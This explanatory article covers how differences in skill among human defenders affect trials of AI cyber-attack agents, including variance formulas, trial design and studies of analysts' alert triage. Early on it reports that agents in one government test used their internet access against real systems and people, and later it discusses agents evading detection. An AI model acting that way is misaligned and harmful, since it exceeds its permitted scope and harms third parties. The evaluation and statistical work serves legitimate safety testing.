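# How differences in skill among human cyber defenders affect tests of AI attack agents

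## What a test of an AI attacker against human defenders measures

An AI attack agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and scanning software, that plans and carries out intrusions into computer networks with little or no human direction. In an intrusion trial, evaluators give the agent a set of goals inside a cyber range, an isolated group of machines that imitates an organisation's real systems. People defend the range, and the evaluators record how far the agent gets. The defenders are called the blue team and the attacker, whether human or machine, the red team.

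The isolation matters because agents with internet access can use it against real systems and people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents internet access during one cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real systems and people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and beginning to monitor runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

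### From first access to recovery

The stages of an intrusion follow a fairly standard order. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists them as reconnaissance, initial access, a lasting foothold, theft of credentials, privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights), lateral movement from one machine to the next, and the objective. The objective is typically control of the Windows domain, the central system that decides who may log in to which machine. Evaluators often skip the first stages. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute's ranges started from the assumption that the attacker had just got in.

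Defenders detect an attack, investigate it, contain it and then recover from it. In most large organisations this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that monitors systems and responds to attacks. Suppose the agent has stolen an employee's password and uses it at three in the morning to open a file server. Monitoring software flags the unusual login and raises an alert, which joins a queue of hundreds of others. A first-level analyst then does alert triage, which means deciding whether the alert points to a real attack. The analyst checks whether the employee works nights and whether the IT department scheduled a backup under that account, then closes the alert if the login seems harmless or escalates it if not.

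A second-level analyst then investigates. This takes longer because the alert shows only one login, and the analyst tries to find out how the intruder got the password, which other machines the account has touched, and whether there is a second way in. The team then contains the intrusion, usually by cutting the affected machines off from the network and disabling the account. To recover, it removes whatever the intruder left behind, changes passwords and rebuilds machines that can no longer be trusted. Above the second level, many SOCs have senior specialists who look for intruders that set off no alert. The division of work varies, and in a small organisation one person may do all of it.

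A weakness of this arrangement is that more skilled analysts never see an alert that a first-level analyst wrongly closes. They get another chance to catch the agent only if it triggers another alert or if someone actively searches for intruders.

### Scoring the trial

Evaluators usually want to know whether the agent reached its goals, whether and when the blue team detected it, and how long the team took to contain it. Simple trials record only success or failure, but more detailed ones divide the attack into steps and count how many the agent completed, so an attack that stalled still gets partial credit.

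These measures mostly describe the agent when the network has no defenders, but with a blue team present they also depend on the team. An agent reaches its goal only if it gets there before the team stops it, so the result depends on the speed of both. Detection requires an agent that leaves traces and an analyst who recognises them. Containment may be quick because the agent was noisy, because the analyst was fast, or because the person with authority to disconnect a server happened to be at their desk. Even the number of steps completed, which seems to measure only attacking skill, stops rising once a defender disconnects the right machine.

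The same attackers can get very different results against different defenders. In a 2026 case, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sent its human red team against a water and wastewater operator and a government services body at the same time, using the same playbook. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water operator's defenders quickly detected and blocked the attack, while the government body failed to act on its alerts. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the water operator's staff isolated infected computers after 10, 2 and 20 minutes in three separate instances. At the government body, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones. The red team ended up reading the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed.

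Judged by time to containment, this red team did poorly against the water operator, whose defenders acted quickly on individual machines, and well against the other organisation, which did not detect it. Yet it reached its goal at both sites by taking over the entire Windows domain, so a trial that recorded only success or failure would have missed the difference between the two defending teams. Two organisations are a very small sample, and their networks differed as well as their staff, so the contrast does not isolate the skill of the analysts. It does show that time to containment cannot be interpreted without knowing who the defenders were.

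In its SILENTSHIELD exercises, CISA assesses an organisation's security by measuring how long an attacker could stay on its network. An evaluator of AI agents would use the same measurement to assess the attacker. Both uses are legitimate, but each is valid only if the opposing side stays the same.

### Hits, false alarms and precision

Measuring the defenders' side of a test means counting their judgements, and the terms for this can be confusing because "false alarm rate" has two meanings. Suppose monitoring tools raise 1,000 alerts during a trial, the agent's activity caused 60 of them, and one analyst judges every alert.

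| | Analyst calls it an attack | Analyst dismisses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caused by the agent | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Harmless alert | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| Total | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

The analyst recognises 45 of the 60 real attack alerts, a hit rate of 75%, and mistakes 47 of the 940 harmless alerts for attacks, a false alarm rate of 5%. Of the 92 alerts the analyst flags as attacks, 45 are real, a precision of 49%. The analyst clears 95% of the harmless alerts but is still wrong about half the time when raising the alarm, because harmless alerts far outnumber real ones.

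For a detection tool, practitioners instead use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of the tool's alerts that turn out to be harmless. In the table that is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a similar figure from a vendor, which counted 94.1% of AI-related SOC alerts as noise. A 5% false alarm rate for a person and a 94% false alarm rate for a tool can describe the same shift, so comparing them would be meaningless.

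These rates also depend on both the agent and the analyst, and precision shows this most clearly. If a stealthier agent causes 20 alerts instead of 60, an equally skilled analyst catches 15 of them and still raises 47 false alarms, so precision drops from 49% to 24%. The hit rate stays the same only because the example fixes it at 75%. An agent whose traces look like ordinary office work would lower it too.

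The hit rate also depends on whether one counts alerts or attacks. If all 60 alerts came from a single intrusion, the analyst missed a quarter of the alerts but still recognised the attack, so the hit rate counted by attacks is one out of one. Whether recognising the attack helped depends on how early the analyst did so.

### Why evaluators now want defenders in the network

For years, most cyber tests of AI models had no defender. They usually used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model attacks a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text. A program can grade the result by checking whether the string is correct. Ghanem complained that the networks in these challenges are tiny and flat, with few false trails, and that challenges with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find. He said the first thing he would want to check is probably whether a model can avoid getting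 caught.

AISI built its ranges to fix some of this. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 14 hours. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run in that study, with a higher token limit, reached step 22. Soon afterwards, models were completing all 32 steps. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

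In the same post AISI described its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" and said that it would add active defences. Because there were no defenders, the scores are limited evidence about attacks on a watched network. The comparison is also simpler, since a gap between 6 and 3 can come only from the models, the way AISI ran them, and luck. With only ten attempts each, luck could have a considerable effect.

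The next range was much harder to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

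*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists Zero Energy's defences: a single login shared across services, a separate machine reserved for administrators' most sensitive work, signing or encryption of the traffic inside the network, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that tries to recognise and block malicious activity. The range had no SOC, and no human or AI responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence that these models can get through such defences without help, but it leaves open how they would fare if someone were monitoring the network.

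The running times suggest how much a guard could change. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. In an unwatched network this made no difference to the score, and both models got full marks. Now imagine, as pure arithmetic, a blue team that finds and evicts any intruder after 24 hours. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run would already have succeeded and the median GPT-6 Astra run would have failed. A team that needed 48 hours would be too late for both, and one that needed ten would stop both. Whether the two models look different would depend on which team turned up for work. (Real agents might hurry, or hide, if they knew that someone was looking for them.)

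Rankings from empty networks may also not carry over to defended ones. The security company Irregular scores evasion separately from success at attacking. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model won every completed run on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol won none, but their evasion scores were effectively the same, at 52% and 51%. This is only a hint, because Irregular's evasion tasks are short, separate exercises and not contests with a live SOC.

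In a RAND study, human participants with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges. In a later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with only simple prompts and minimal supervision. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Because these challenges were no longer hard enough, the researchers concluded that useful tests will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They cautioned that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that they "depend on the skill of the defenders".

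Suppose an evaluator follows RAND's advice and recruits two blue teams, because a team that has already seen an attack would be better prepared for it the second time. Agent A faces one team and takes over the domain in an afternoon. Agent B faces the other, which removes it from the network within forty minutes. Agent A may be the more dangerous attacker, or a first-level analyst on the team it faced may have dismissed the one alert that mattered and would have done the same against agent B. The evaluator has only two results but four unknowns, the skill of each agent and of each team, and so cannot tell from the scores whether the agent or the team made the difference.

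## How a defender's skill enters the result

To separate an agent's strength from a team's, statisticians write each result as a sum of parts. Let the result be the number of steps that an agent completes in a 32-step attack before the blue team stops it. For a single run,

result = overall mean + agent effect + defender effect + agent-by-defender interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average number of steps completed across all agents, teams and runs, say 16. The agent effect is the difference between one agent's average and that mean. An agent that finds stored passwords quickly might have an effect of +3. The defender effect is the same measure for a team. A team that isolates suspicious machines within minutes might have an effect of −4, because agents complete four fewer steps against it than against the average team. The interaction is how far the result for a particular agent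 and team differs from what the other effects predict. The agent might get 2 steps further than predicted if it works mainly with legitimate administrators' tools and the team mainly looks for malware. Noise is whatever changes between runs of the same agent against the same team. For example, an analyst might happen to open the right log early, reducing the agent's result by 1 step.

The agent then completes 16 + 3 − 4 + 2 − 1 = 16 steps. The evaluator sees only this total, which equals the overall mean even though both the agent and the team are better than average.

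Some of the noise comes from the agent, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests in which people work with an AI, gives this randomness its own term, but notes that it can't be separated from the remaining noise when each person works with the AI only once per task. The range also adds noise. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), researchers ran 134 episodes with human and automated defenders, and before each one they randomly chose the settings for the simulated office workers and one of two attacker configurations. If researchers record such a factor, they can give it its own term; otherwise it counts as noise.

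### The error in a comparison of two agents

Let D be the variance of the defender effects, which is the average squared distance between a team's effect and the average effect. If D is 16, a team's effect is typically about 4 steps from the average. Let I be the variance of the interactions and E the variance of the noise.

Suppose agent A faces n teams, with m runs against each, and agent B faces n other teams. Averaging the m runs against one team divides E by m, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. It does nothing to the team's defender effect or to the interaction, which are the same in every one of those runs. Averaging over the n teams then divides everything by n, so agent A's average score has a variance of (D + I + E/m)/n. Agent B's has the same variance, and when one independent quantity is subtracted from another, their variances add:

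Different teams for each agent: variance of the difference = 2(D + I + E/m)/n

Now let the same n teams face both agents, and subtract agent B's average from agent A's within each team. The defender effect is in both averages, so it cancels. The two interactions and the two averages of noise remain, with a variance of 2(I + E/m) for one team. Averaging over the teams gives:

Same teams for both agents: variance of the difference = 2(I + E/m)/n

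The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it gives the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. The second design also needs n teams instead of 2n, though each team does twice as many runs.

Psychologists know this result well. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that differences in participants' average responses add to the error when each participant sees only one condition, but cancel out when everyone sees both. They recommend showing everyone both conditions because this gives the study more statistical power, or a better chance of detecting a real difference. They also warn that the order of the conditions can affect the results, that effects of the first condition can carry over into the second, and that participants may guess what the study is about.

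Giving both treatments in every unit can greatly reduce the number of units a trial needs. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, used records from intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand to plan a trial that could detect a 10% cut in patients' length of stay. The trial would need 196 units if each gave only one of two treatments, but the two countries have only 37 such units. It would need 27 if each gave both treatments in successive years.

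This is surprising because the units differed so little. On the logarithmic scale that Arnup and colleagues used, the variance between units was 0.045 and the variance between patients was 1.360. But each unit would treat 200 eligible patients a year, and averaging over 200 patients shrinks 1.360 to about 0.007. This averaging doesn't reduce the variance between units, which is then the larger source of error. A blue team corresponds to a hospital unit, and a run to a patient. Few evaluators will manage 200 runs per team, so E/m will usually be a bigger part of their error, and using the same teams will save them proportionally less.

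### What more runs cannot fix

Adding runs costs less than recruiting another team of professionals, but raising m without raising n cannot bring the variance below 2(D + I)/n with different teams or 2I/n with the same teams.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of this limit from the planning of a breastfeeding support trial. The trial had 40 midwifery teams, 20 in each arm, and aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. Under the higher assumption about how much the teams differed, the smallest rise it could reliably detect was about 12 percentage points, however many mothers each team looked after.

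The limit is more severe with fewer teams. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* considers a trial with five groups per arm and a true difference between arms of half a standard deviation. If lasting differences between groups make up more than 7.9% of the total variance, no number of observations per group gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even five blue teams per agent would be ambitious for an intrusion trial, and differences between teams would probably account for at least 8% of the variance in the results.

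Tests without humans have the same structure, with questions in place of teams. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), asking a model each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of its average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions the evaluator happened to choose.

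Repeat runs can create false confidence. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, several language models rate the same set of responses. Each setup's ratings agreed closely across five runs (median 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the largest source of error was disagreement among the models about which responses were better, which rerunning one model could not reveal. Similarly, ten nearly identical results against one blue team show that E is small but give no information about D or I.

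The formulas also assume the teams are independent. Two teams from one company, with the same training and written procedures, provide less information than two separate teams. The evaluator also has to assign teams to agents at random, because if the stronger teams all face agent A, the comparison is biased and neither formula will show it.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that nothing carries over from one run to the next. An evaluator can rebuild the range and restart the agent with no memory of its last attempt, but the analysts will remember it, so the second agent tested faces a better-prepared team. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that independent repeat answers are easy to get from a language model but not from people, who "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts".

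Even without learning, a team may perform better in one week than in another. This drift does not cancel when the same team faces both agents at different times, so it acts like extra interaction variance. In the plan by Arnup and colleagues, assuming less stable hospital units raised the number needed from 27 to 77.

### These defenders or defenders in general

Both formulas treat the teams as a sample from a larger population, which is not always what the evaluator wants. A bank, for example, might ask which of two agents is the greater threat to its own SOC. In statistical terms, its defenders are then fixed. The way each agent interacts with that SOC is part of what the bank wants to measure, so it doesn't count as error, and if the same n teams face both agents, the variance falls to 2E/(nm). Wang compares this to a driving theory test with published questions, where all that matters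 is whether the learner can answer those particular questions.

However, if a trial used different teams for each agent, treating the defenders as fixed removes D from the standard error but leaves the skill gap between the two groups of teams in the result. That gap is a constant error, so you can't detect it by repeating the runs.

Most published evaluations are meant to show how an agent would fare against human defenders in general. The defenders are then random, meaning that the evaluator could have used others and wants the conclusion to hold for them too. An error bar that is valid only for the particular defenders tested can't support that general claim. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this kind of mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his argument with two imaginary experimenters. One wants to show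 that people handle nouns better than verbs and the other wants to show the opposite, but there is no real difference. Each picks a small set of nouns and verbs and tests it on many people. Both can get a statistically significant result, in opposite directions, because one happened to pick easy nouns and the other easy verbs. Testing more people on the same words would only make each experimenter more confident in the wrong conclusion.

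The same argument applies to intrusion trials, with blue teams in place of words and runs in place of participants. One laboratory might test agent A against three weak teams and agent B against three strong ones, while another, by chance, does the reverse. After a hundred runs per team, each laboratory would have a very precise estimate, but they would disagree about which agent is more dangerous.

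Ball and colleagues also measured how large such an error can be. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count how often a word appeared in a list of 20 items, 500 times with each of two wordings of the question. It was right 48.2% of the time with one wording and 76.2% with the other. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 points, so anyone who had tried only one wording would have been misled about how well the model counts. When something else varies, such as the wording, a margin computed from repeat trials alone is only a lower bound on the true margin of error.

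Psychologists kept making the mistake long after Clark's paper. Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that researchers seldom accounted for the sampling of their materials, despite numerous warnings. Their later review gives an example very close to the blue-team case. In a trial of a new treatment for depression, researchers compare patients but ignore that a limited number of therapists treated them. Such an analysis produces too many false positives, and its results may not apply to other therapists.

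*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that researchers can treat something as random without selecting it at random, as long as they could have chosen others. An evaluator could therefore treat blue teams as random even after recruiting whoever was available. That seems right for the standard error, but it does not settle which population the conclusion applies to. A trial with student volunteers supports claims about people like those students, however the evaluator analyses it.

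Analysts usually estimate D, I and E with a mixed model, a regression that treats some effects as random draws. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argue in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that such models generalise best when they include every random effect the design allows. For an intrusion trial in which the same teams face every agent, that means including the interaction as well as the defender effect. Judd and colleagues explain that each agent must face each team at least twice, because a single run can't separate the interaction from noise.

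Any estimate of D from only a few teams will be poor. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* estimated the variance between three models in simulated data at 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator with three blue teams should expect about as much uncertainty in D.

### Why raw scores exaggerate differences in skill

A natural way to learn how much defenders differ is to give a group of analysts the same kind of task and look at the spread of their scores. That spread is always wider, on average, than the spread of their skill, because

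observed variance = variance in skill + variance from chance

Suppose ten analysts each judge 20 alerts caused by real attacks, and every analyst has a true hit rate of exactly 0.7. If the judgements are independent, the standard deviation of an analyst's score is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the hit rate and k is the number of alerts. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points. In a typical group of ten, the top analyst would recognise about 17 of the 20 attacks and the bottom one about 11. The gap between their scores, 85% and 55%, would be due entirely to chance, but it could easily be mistaken for a difference in skill.

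Suppose a real study finds a standard deviation of 15 points. The observed variance is 15² = 225, and chance accounts for about 105 of it. The remaining 120 comes from differences in skill, which therefore have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Reliability, the share of the observed variance that reflects lasting differences, is 120/225, a little over half. An analyst who scored 85%, 15 points above the average, probably has a true hit rate closer to 78%. An evaluator who forms a blue team from the top scorers on a short pretest will therefore get a weaker team than the scores suggest.

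Longer tests make each analyst's score more reliable, because chance variance is inversely proportional to the number of alerts. With 80 alerts per analyst, it would be about 26 instead of 105, and reliability would rise to about 0.8. Testing more analysts would give a better estimate of the spread but would not make any one score more reliable. Ten analysts are very few for estimating the spread. If all ten were equally skilled, their scores would still have a standard deviation between about 6 and 15 points in 95% of such studies. The study with a standard deviation of 15 points is therefore only just outside the range that chance alone would usually produce.

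The formula for chance can also overstate how much scores vary by chance. If all ten analysts see the same 20 alerts, and 14 are obvious to everyone while 6 are too hard for anyone, every analyst scores 70% every time and chance adds no variation. Real alerts fall somewhere between this case and the one the formula assumes. A live agent adds chance variation because each analyst faces a slightly different attack, so an analyst may score low because the agent's run was unusually stealthy.

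Reliability also depends on who takes the test. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) cites earlier work in which essay exam scores were less dependable for students writing in a second language than for native speakers. A set of alerts that separates novices from experts very well may be almost useless for ranking the experts, because their skills differ less while chance affects their scores about as much.

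The same correction applies to whole teams. If one agent attacks several teams m times each, the variance between the teams' average results estimates D + I + E/m. Treating that variance as D alone overstates how much the defenders differ.

### Yes-or-no results and detection times

Adding effects together works well for a count of steps but badly for a result such as "took over the domain" or "did not", since a sum of effects could predict a 110% chance of success. The standard solution is to add the effects on the scale of log-odds. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the model becomes

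log-odds of success = overall level + agent effect + defender effect + interaction

The model has no separate noise term because the outcome of each attack is already random. An attack with a 70% chance of success, for example, will sometimes fail. If p is the chance of success, the outcome's variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%.

On this scale, an agent that doubles the odds of success has the same advantage against every team, but its advantage in percentage points depends on the defenders. Doubling the odds might raise the success rate from 50% to 67% against an average team, from 10% to 18% against a strong one, and from 90% to 95% against a weak one. An evaluator who compares percentages would see an apparent interaction between agent and team, although the model contains none. It is also hard to tell two agents apart by testing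 them against very weak or very strong teams, because nearly every run ends the same way.

Both variance formulas still work approximately on the percentage scale for planning a trial, if the average of p(1 − p) replaces E. They fail when results are few or extreme. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/12) = 0, even though a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-curve error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulations, Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a starting assumption about plausible success rates, gave narrower intervals for the same accuracy.

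Most detections may come within an hour and a few after days, and those few dominate the average time to detection. Taking logarithms reduces their influence, which is why Arnup and colleagues did so for hospital stays. Effects then multiply the detection time instead of adding to it, so a team might detect intrusions in half the usual time, whether that means 20 minutes instead of 40 or 5 hours instead of 10. The model and both formulas apply to log-time without further change, as long as the team detects every attack.

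The defending team often does not detect the agent before the test ends. Suppose an evaluator stops each run after 24 hours, and in five runs the team detects the agent after 1, 2 and 4 hours and twice not at all. Leaving out the two undetected attacks gives an average of 2.3 hours, which makes the team look much faster than it was. Counting them as 24 hours gives an average of 11 hours, which is still too low because detection would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call the detection times for these two attacks censored, because the evaluator knows only that they exceed 24 hours.

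Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses that information. It models the rate of detection among attacks that are still undetected, and the agent effect, defender effect and interaction raise or lower the logarithm of that rate. The simplest version assumes a constant rate and estimates it by dividing the number of detections by the total observation time. Here that is 3 detections in 1 + 2 + 4 + 24 + 24 = 55 hours, or about one every 18 hours.

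Dropping undetected attacks can also reverse a comparison between agents. For example, a team might catch agent A in all five runs, each time after three hours, and catch agent B only once, after one hour, in a run where agent B was careless. Among detected attacks, agent B looks easier to catch because it was caught sooner.

A run can also end because the agent reaches its goal, so the evaluator needs to record whether success or detection came first, and when. If the agent succeeds after five hours, the evaluator should not treat the run like one that was simply stopped at five hours, because a fast agent leaves the defenders less time to find it.

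## How much individual analysts differ in judging alerts

A team's defender effect depends on many small decisions about alerts. Researchers can test these decisions more easily than other parts of defenders' work, because they can show the same alerts to many people and check every answer against a key.

### Where two analysts part ways

Several first-level analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, judged an alert labelled "Possible Dridex", which refers to malware that steals banking passwords. The detection rule had matched a JA3 hash, a short code that summarises how a program sets up an encrypted connection. Harmless programs can produce the same code as malware, so these alerts are often false. This one was real, because researchers had fed recorded malware traffic into a copy of the SOC's systems.

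*'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes how the analysts disagreed. Two dismissed the alert because they had seen many false alarms from JA3 rules and the connection had carried only nine packets (the small units in which networks transmit data), which seemed too few to matter. Other analysts also distrusted JA3, and one remarked, "It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us." But they checked what else had triggered alerts around that time and found the same outside address in an alert about a backdoor, so they escalated.

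These other analysts followed a routine of 13 checks in four stages, which the researchers had developed with senior security staff. The analyst first judges whether the alert is relevant by checking how specific and how old the detection rule is, and whether the SOC has agreed to watch the machine. In the second stage, the analyst looks at past cases of the same alert and at other alerts from around the same time. The third stage covers the logs, the amount of traffic and the targeted machine's normal behaviour. In the last stage, the analyst looks into the attacker and checks whether the attack worked. The two analysts who missed Dridex had considered only the alert's history and the packet count.

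Without such a routine, analysts investigate alerts in quite different ways. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), five first-level analysts at the same SOC thought aloud while judging 80 alerts each. They looked at logs and other context in 97% of investigations, but at each of three other kinds of information in only about half. One analyst began every investigation of a real attack by reading the detection rule. Another went back and forth between the logs and the reputation of an outside address eight times in a single investigation.

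The analysts also stopped early when they could. The median investigation took eight steps for a real attack and four for a harmless alert. One analyst began a scan alert by asking whether the targeted machine had replied, hoping to dismiss the alert at once. This is sensible when most alerts are failed scans, but analysts who do it miss a real attack when the first clue is misleading. In the 2023 study, an analyst dismissed backdoor traffic because it had only 10 packets and the analyst took "below 50" to mean harmless. The SOC had no such limit for this kind of alert. The number came from a different attack, in which the intruder guesses passwords for remote logins.

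### An experiment with 51 participants

Measuring how much people differ in judging alerts requires giving them all the same ones. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) presents a web application of the same name built for this purpose. Its alerts all concern "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities within less time than the journey would take. In the paper's examples, logins from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers, are cause for alarm, but logins from Miami and London 0.9 hours apart are harmless if the Miami login came through a mobile network, because a phone abroad may first connect through its home country. Participants could consult a playbook that explained such cases and listed typical travel times.

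*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reports results for 51 participants, mostly students. Of the 50 alerts, 25 were false for 25 of the participants, and 43 (86%) were false for the other 26. No participant knew the proportion of false alerts or received feedback.

Median precision was 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. This appears in the paper's abstract as "47% lower", but the drop is 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. Hit rates did not differ significantly, with medians of 83% and 86%. The second group's median time was 40% longer, at 18.8 minutes compared with 13.4.

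The difference in time may be partly due to who was in each group. The paper describes the assignment as random, but Roden accidentally put all 20 students from one class into the 50% group, according to his master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), which first reported the experiment. Most people who had volunteered individually were in the other group, and volunteers worked more slowly than students who came with their class.

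For an intrusion trial, the spread within each group matters more than the difference between the groups. Hit rates ranged from 31% to 100% in the 50% group (standard deviation 19 points) and from 29% to 100% in the 86% group (standard deviation 25 points). The slowest person in each group took nearly three times as long as the fastest.

Hit rates varied more in the second group largely because each rests on only seven real alerts, which gives luck more influence. By the formula for chance in the previous section, a group with an average hit rate of 69% on seven alerts would have a standard deviation of about 17 points even if everyone were equally good. For the first group, with 25 real alerts and an average of 78%, it would be about 8 points. Subtracting the chance variance leaves similar standard deviations, about 17 points in the first group and 18 in the second, so the results give little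 evidence that people differ more when real attacks are rare. Reliability was about 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

These reliabilities come from a single session and can't separate skill from effort. Someone who clicks through quickly to earn course credit scores low on all parts of the test, just as someone with a lasting lack of ability would. Roden suspected several participants of rushing in this way. When he removed the fastest quarter, all of whom came from the two classes, the average hit rate in the 50% group rose by about 4 points.

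The alerts also differed a great deal in how well they separated skilled analysts from less skilled ones. Roden and Layman compared the best and worst scorers on each alert. About half of the alerts separated the two clearly, and more than a quarter were so easy that they hardly separated them at all. At least one was misleading, and low scorers got it right more often than high scorers. Several alerts involving mobile phones were hard for everyone in the 50% group, possibly because the relevant advice was near the end of the playbook.

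### How the answer key changed the results

The thesis gives the second group's false alarm rate as 96%, with two real alerts and 48 harmless ones. The later paper, *Cry Wolf*, gives 86%, which is the figure to use. Both report the same group sizes and average working times, so they describe the same people and sessions. Apparently the researchers changed the answer key, reclassifying five alerts as real. Of the 73 alerts in the whole collection, the thesis counts 25 as real and 48 as harmless, while *Cry Wolf* counts 30 and 43, although its own list of scenarios still adds up to 25 and 48.

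Changing the key lowered the average hit rate of the 26 participants in the second group from 98% to 69%, although none of them had changed an answer. Under the old key, they made only one mistake in 52 judgements of real alerts. Under the new key, nearly all the misses, and so nearly all the spread in hit rates, came from the five alerts that had been reclassified as real, which participants escalated a little over half of the time.

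The 18-point spread in that group therefore mostly measures how people handled a few ambiguous cases, on which the researchers themselves appear to have changed their minds. Such ambiguity is less of a problem when an AI agent carries out the attack, because evaluators can use the agent's logs to identify which alerts it caused, but it is a serious problem for any pretest of analysts that uses alerts from ordinary operations, where the answer key is just another analyst's opinion.

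### When a precision gap is only arithmetic

The large drop in precision might suggest that people judge worse when false alarms surround them. But precision also falls when real alerts are rarer, as in the earlier example of the stealthier agent, and this explains most of the drop and perhaps all of it. If h is the analyst's hit rate, f the analyst's false alarm rate and b the share of alerts that are real, then

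precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Two equally skilled analysts can differ in precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real, if one sees a higher proportion of real alerts. For example, an analyst might recognise 80% of real alerts and wrongly escalate 20% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 alerts are real, the analyst correctly escalates 40 and wrongly escalates 10, so precision is 80%. If only 14 are real, the analyst correctly escalates about 11 and wrongly escalates about 17, so precision falls to 39%. If only one is real, precision is about 4%.

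For the real participants, the published average hit rates and overall accuracy imply that the 50% group accepted about 28% of harmless alerts and the 86% group about 23%. If the 50% group had judged the 86% group's alerts with its own hit rate and false alarm rate, its precision would have been about 0.31, compared with the 86% group's actual median of 0.33. The thesis directly reports how often each group dismissed harmless alerts under the old key, and the 86% group again did at least as well as the 50% group, at 74% against 68%.

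Layman and Roden suggest that people who see few real alarms may never learn what one looks like, or may escalate more to be safe, as one participant in the second group reported doing. Both psychological explanations are plausible, but neither is needed to explain the precision figures.

Rarity may still affect hit rates. Layman and Roden cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people missed a larger share of malicious emails as these became rarer, down to one in a hundred. Layman and Roden's own groups were so small that their test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average hit rate was 9 points lower in the 86% group, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 20 points.

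The same arithmetic can make experts look better than novices when they are not. Roden reported that the two participants with a background in cybersecurity had much higher precision than the novices, 0.77 against 0.49, and took this as a sign that experience matters. But both were in the group where half the alerts were real, while the novices were spread over both groups. On measures that do not depend on the mix of real and harmless alerts, the two did almost the same as the novices. They caught 90% of real alerts against the novices' 89%, and correctly dismissed 72% of harmless ones against 70%. Two people are also too few to settle whether experience matters.

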